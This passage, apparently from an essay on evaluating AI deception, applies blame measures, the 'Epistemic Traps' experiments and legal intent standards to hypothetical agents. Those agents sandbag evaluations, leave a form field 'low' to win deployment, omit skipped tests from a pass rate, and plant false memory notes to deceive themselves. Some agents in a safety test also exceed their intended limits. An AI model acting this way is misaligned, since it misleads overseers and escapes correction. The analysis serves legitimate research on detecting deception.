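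In their example, ten excellent marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the rest have responsibility 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who is wrongly certain that his rifle has blanks has responsibility 1 and blame 0. One who is wrongly certain that his rifle has the live bullets has responsibility 0 and blame 1.

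The first mistaken marksman resembles the agent with the prefilled form, which misled the human unwittingly. The second resembles the sandbagging model, which expected to fool an examiner but fooled nobody. But degree of blame can't replace the test for intention, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out what the agent wanted and what else it could have done. For example, a marksman who hates his orders has the same degree of blame as one who enjoys them.

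The measure does help with small doubts. Suppose the agent with the form gives probability s to the human relying on the report. Leaving "low" in place has responsibility 1 for the agent's deployment if the human relies on the report and 0 otherwise, so the agent's degree of blame is s. The intention test treated agents with s = 0.001 and s = 1 alike, but an evaluator who also reports the degree of blame can show how different they are.

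### The doctor who should have known

The result also depends on whose probabilities go into the sum. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who treats a patient with a drug, unaware that it harms people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The treatment has responsibility 1 for the death. In the doctor's epistemic state the drug can't cause death, so his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the side effect is well documented, so the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high relative to the epistemic state he would then have had.

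The lawyer corrects the doctor's causal model, which was wrong about what the drug does, and his picture of the context, which left out the patient's condition. The agent that skipped the first page of the form also had a wrong causal model. Its degree of blame is 0 relative to its own epistemic state. If reading the page would have made it 95 per cent sure that the human relied on the report, its degree of blame is 0.95 relative to the state it would then have been in.

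Halpern writes of the doctor case that the definition doesn't settle which epistemic state to use. The agent's actual state is relevant to intent, while the state it should have had may suit liability better. Similarly, in their account of blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would generally excuse an agent that thought its act couldn't affect the outcome, but only if its beliefs were reasonable. They would replace the person's own probabilities with more appropriate ones for a driver who thinks an accident unlikely after several beers, or a lazy doctor who hasn't read the warnings he received.

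They also reduce blame when the better alternative was costly. Their formula multiplies the increase in the probability of the bad outcome, compared with the alternative, by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of the alternative and a larger N makes that cost count less. If N is 10 and reading the page and correcting the field costs 1, the agent's blame for the human's false belief falls from 0.95 to 0.855. If the agent would have had to search thousands of pages, at a cost of 9, blame falls to 0.095.

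None of these adjustments applies to intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply the proviso about reasonable beliefs only to blameworthiness, and they judge whether Louis intended his uncle's death by what Louis believed. Using the fourth model to decide whether an agent deceived therefore goes beyond their account.

### Agents that misjudge the risk of being caught

The doctor could have looked the drug up, but some agents may stay wrong however much evidence they see. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, model an agent that repeatedly chooses between an honest action and a deceptive one. In their experiments honesty always pays 10, while deception pays 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. Deception is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below

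$$\frac{100-10}{100-(-100)} = 0.45$$

The agent doesn't know the true chance of being caught. It can believe only values within a certain range, and after deceiving enough times it settles on the value in that range closest to the rate at which it gets caught. Suppose the true chance is 0.7, so deception loses 40 on average. An agent that can believe only values from 0 to 0.1 settles on 0.1, expects deception to earn 80, and keeps deceiving.

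An agent that considers risks from 0.1 to 0.6 settles on 0.6, expects to lose 20 by deceiving, and turns honest. But if it has always been honest, it has no evidence about the risk, so it might believe 0.1 and try deceiving. Xu and colleagues call deception "rationalizable" for this agent because a belief consistent with its experience would justify deceiving. Deception isn't an equilibrium, because an agent that keeps deceiving learns from the results that it should stop.

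They tested these predictions on six language models, using system prompts to simulate the ranges. Each trial lasted 50 rounds, and the model could see the results of the last ten.

| Simulated range | Prediction if the true chance is above 0.45 | What the language models did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.1 | Keeps deceiving | Deceived nearly every time, even as the true chance approached 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | Can stay honest, but deception remains rationalizable | Deceived less as the true chance rose, but often didn't stop completely |
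| 0.9 to 1 | Stays honest | Almost never deceived, even when the true chance was 0 |

Xu and colleagues call it misspecification when the true risk lies outside the agent's range, and identification failure when it lies inside the range but the agent hasn't learned it. Which behaviour can last depends on where the range lies relative to 0.45, not on this distinction. The value 0.7 lies outside both ranges in the example, yet one agent learns enough to stop and the other never does.

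Nor does the difference affect whether these agents deceived. They were wrong about getting caught, and no clause of the definition mentions that. An agent that expects to get away with a lie still means its listener to believe it. (The model from Xu and colleagues has no variable for a listener's belief at all. They label one of the actions deceptive, so their results concern how long such an action persists and can't establish that anyone was deceived.)

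The distinction matters more when the agent is wrong about its listener. Imagine two agents that leave "low" in the form because they think nobody reads it. The first would keep thinking so whatever it read, while the second would have changed its mind if it had looked at the first page. Both misled the human unwittingly, so the verdict on deception is the same, but they differ in blame. The second agent could have had the better model. The first couldn't, so it makes no sense to say it should have, and the fault lies with whoever built or trained it.

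We blame a drunk driver even though he may be incapable of judging the risk by the time he drives, because he was capable when he started drinking. An AI agent usually hasn't chosen the training that limited its beliefs, so here too the question is whether the developer is to blame.

Sometimes the agent does produce its own false belief. An agent with a memory file could write "nobody reads the form" in it, knowing this is false, so that in later sessions it would leave the field alone without believing it was misleading anyone. Its later reports are sincere. But it planned to mislead the human when it wrote the note, so by its own model at that time, it intended to deceive her. An evaluator who suspects self-deception should therefore look for an earlier act of this kind before abandoning the agent's own model.

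It can be hard to say which limits belong to the agent. In the experiments, one system prompt made the language models ignore repeated failures, and a different prompt made the same models cautious. If the agent is the model together with the first prompt, it may have been unable to learn, though the model alone could.

### How courts treat mistaken beliefs

An algorithm can't commit a crime, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person, but courts have long had to decide whether to judge defendants by what they believed or by what they should have believed. Ashton recounts that in DPP v Smith, a British case reported in 1961, the court applied an objective test, under which a person intended a result if a reasonable person would judge it the natural consequence of the act. The test didn't last, partly because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Courts now ask whether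 the accused foresaw the result.

In practice the two tests give similar results, because the more obvious a consequence was, the harder it is to believe someone who denies having foreseen it. Ashton expects algorithms to differ here, since anyone with access to one can presumably observe its predictions. That seems optimistic for language models, given how hard it is to recover a system's model from its behaviour or its activations. An evaluator, like a jury, will often have to infer what the agent foresaw, and the model the agent ought to have had is useful evidence. If the agent's prompt included the instruction about the form in bold, its claim that it thought nobody read the form is less credible.

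The subjective test also covers people whose plans couldn't have worked. Under the UK's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can intend to do something impossible if they think it is possible. This matches the verdict on the sandbagging model.

Courts can also hold people responsible for side effects while still judging them by their own beliefs. In a Law Commission example that Ashton quotes, someone plants a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, not wanting the passengers to die but knowing that they almost certainly will. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and it can be enough for murder. The test from Ward and colleagues covers only direct intent, so it would not count the deaths as intended. Under the same test, a coding agent that emptied the folder only to free disk space, knowing this would mislead the reviewer, would not have intended to mislead. An evaluator could record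 oblique intent as a separate finding, still using the agent's own model.

Fraud is the closest legal concept to deception, and the outcome of *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023) depended on which standard the U.S. Supreme Court used. The False Claims Act makes people liable for knowingly submitting false claims to the federal government. Two pharmacy companies, SuperValu and Safeway, had to report their "usual and customary" prices to public health programmes. They reported their full retail prices, although they had offered customers discounts for years. The plaintiffs presented evidence that the companies believed their discounted prices were the usual ones and tried to hide them from regulators.

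A lower court had ruled for the companies, holding that they couldn't have acted knowingly if their conduct fitted an objectively reasonable reading of the phrase, even if they had thought their claims false. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this. It held that whether defendants acted knowingly depends on what they believed when they submitted the claims, and it sent the cases back without deciding whether the companies were liable.

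Under the Act, as under the mixed rule, whether the claim was false and whether the defendant knew are separate questions. The case also shows that an objective standard can be the lenient one. Suppose an AI agent reports a "pass rate" that leaves out the tests it skipped. A sensible engineer might understand the term that way, but the agent takes it to include skipped tests and leaves them out to win approval. Judging the agent by the sensible engineer's model would clear it, even though it said what it believed to be false.

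The Supreme Court's reading also covers some agents that at first seemed to escape it. Under the Act, "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance, where someone is aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoids checking. It also includes recklessness, where someone is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the statement is false and makes it anyway. Both depend on what the defendant actually thought. An agent already has the risk in its own model if it suspects somebody relies on the form, sees that it could find out from the first page, and chooses not to look.

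### Negligence and what the agent would have done

One could object that the fourth standard measures negligence rather than deception. This objection is correct about blame. Under the model it should have had, the agent with the form has a degree of blame of 0.95 for being deployed, and that degree would be the same if the agent had no interest in deployment. The agent failed to find out something it should have known, which is what we ordinarily mean by negligence.

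When the fourth model is used in the intention test, an agent that had read the first page and was certain of it would count as intending to be deployed when its capability is high, just as it did under the environment's model. The actual agent had no such plan, so the result describes what it would have intended with that knowledge.

A merely careless agent will correct the field once it is told who reads the form. This agent will give the same false answer, this time deliberately, so a developer who treats the incident as carelessness and improves the instructions could make things worse. But the agent hasn't deceived anyone yet, so a report should describe this as a disposition to deceive.

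The same calculation can also clear an agent that was trying to deceive. Suppose the agent in the evaluation game had overlooked a sentence saying that the human could see its capability and was testing its honesty. The model it should have had is then the environment's model, under which it counts as intending nothing, even though it reported "low" to fool the human. A defender of the fourth standard could avoid this by finding deception whenever the agent has an intention under either model, but that would still put an agent that planned a lie in the same category as one that only failed to read a page.

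The case for a harsher word than negligence is strongest when training produced the false belief because that belief was profitable. If a sales agent sincerely believes that its product suits everyone, and training reinforced that belief because it increased sales, "careless" seems too mild, though the agent still isn't lying. The three clauses can be applied to the developer. If the developer knew what the training was doing and wanted customers to believe the falsehood, the developer deceived them through the agent.

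### Who sets the standard for an AI system

For the doctor, the medical literature gives a fair idea of what he should have known. Ashton asks whether an algorithm should be judged against a "reasonable person" or a "reasonable algorithm", and both standards have problems. A human reviewer might know from colleagues which dashboard people actually read, while an agent that starts each session afresh has only its files. But the agent can read a long manual in seconds, so the effort of reading it may excuse a person and not the agent. A standard based on other AI systems would excuse any blind spot they all share, and would change with every new release.

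A more workable standard is to judge the agent by what it could have concluded from the information it had or could easily have obtained. An evaluator can list that information from the logs, then run the agent again with the overlooked page in its prompt and see whether it now takes account of the reader. If it does, it could have formed the better model. If it doesn't, she can't tell whether it could have, since it may have understood the page and left "low" in place on purpose.

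Whoever sets the standard may have an interest in the result. The developer often wrote the instructions that the agent should have followed. A low standard would mean that the developer's agents never count as negligent, and a high one would shift attention from confusing instructions to the agent.

Evaluators have a different problem, which is hindsight. Halpern points out that if a marksman discovers which rifle was loaded, his degree of blame given what he now knows equals his degree of responsibility. Similarly, an evaluator who fills in the fourth model with everything her investigation uncovered has reproduced the environment's model. She should include only what was available when the agent acted.

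Even then there may be no clear answer. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, a faulty prompt led some agents to believe that they had to go beyond the intended limits. Because the testers had misinformed them, it is hard to say what they should have believed. It is also unclear how confident an agent should be that the people it meets are real. If a system met far more invented people than real ones in training, it may be reasonable for it to assume that the next person is invented, even when that person is a real software maintainer.
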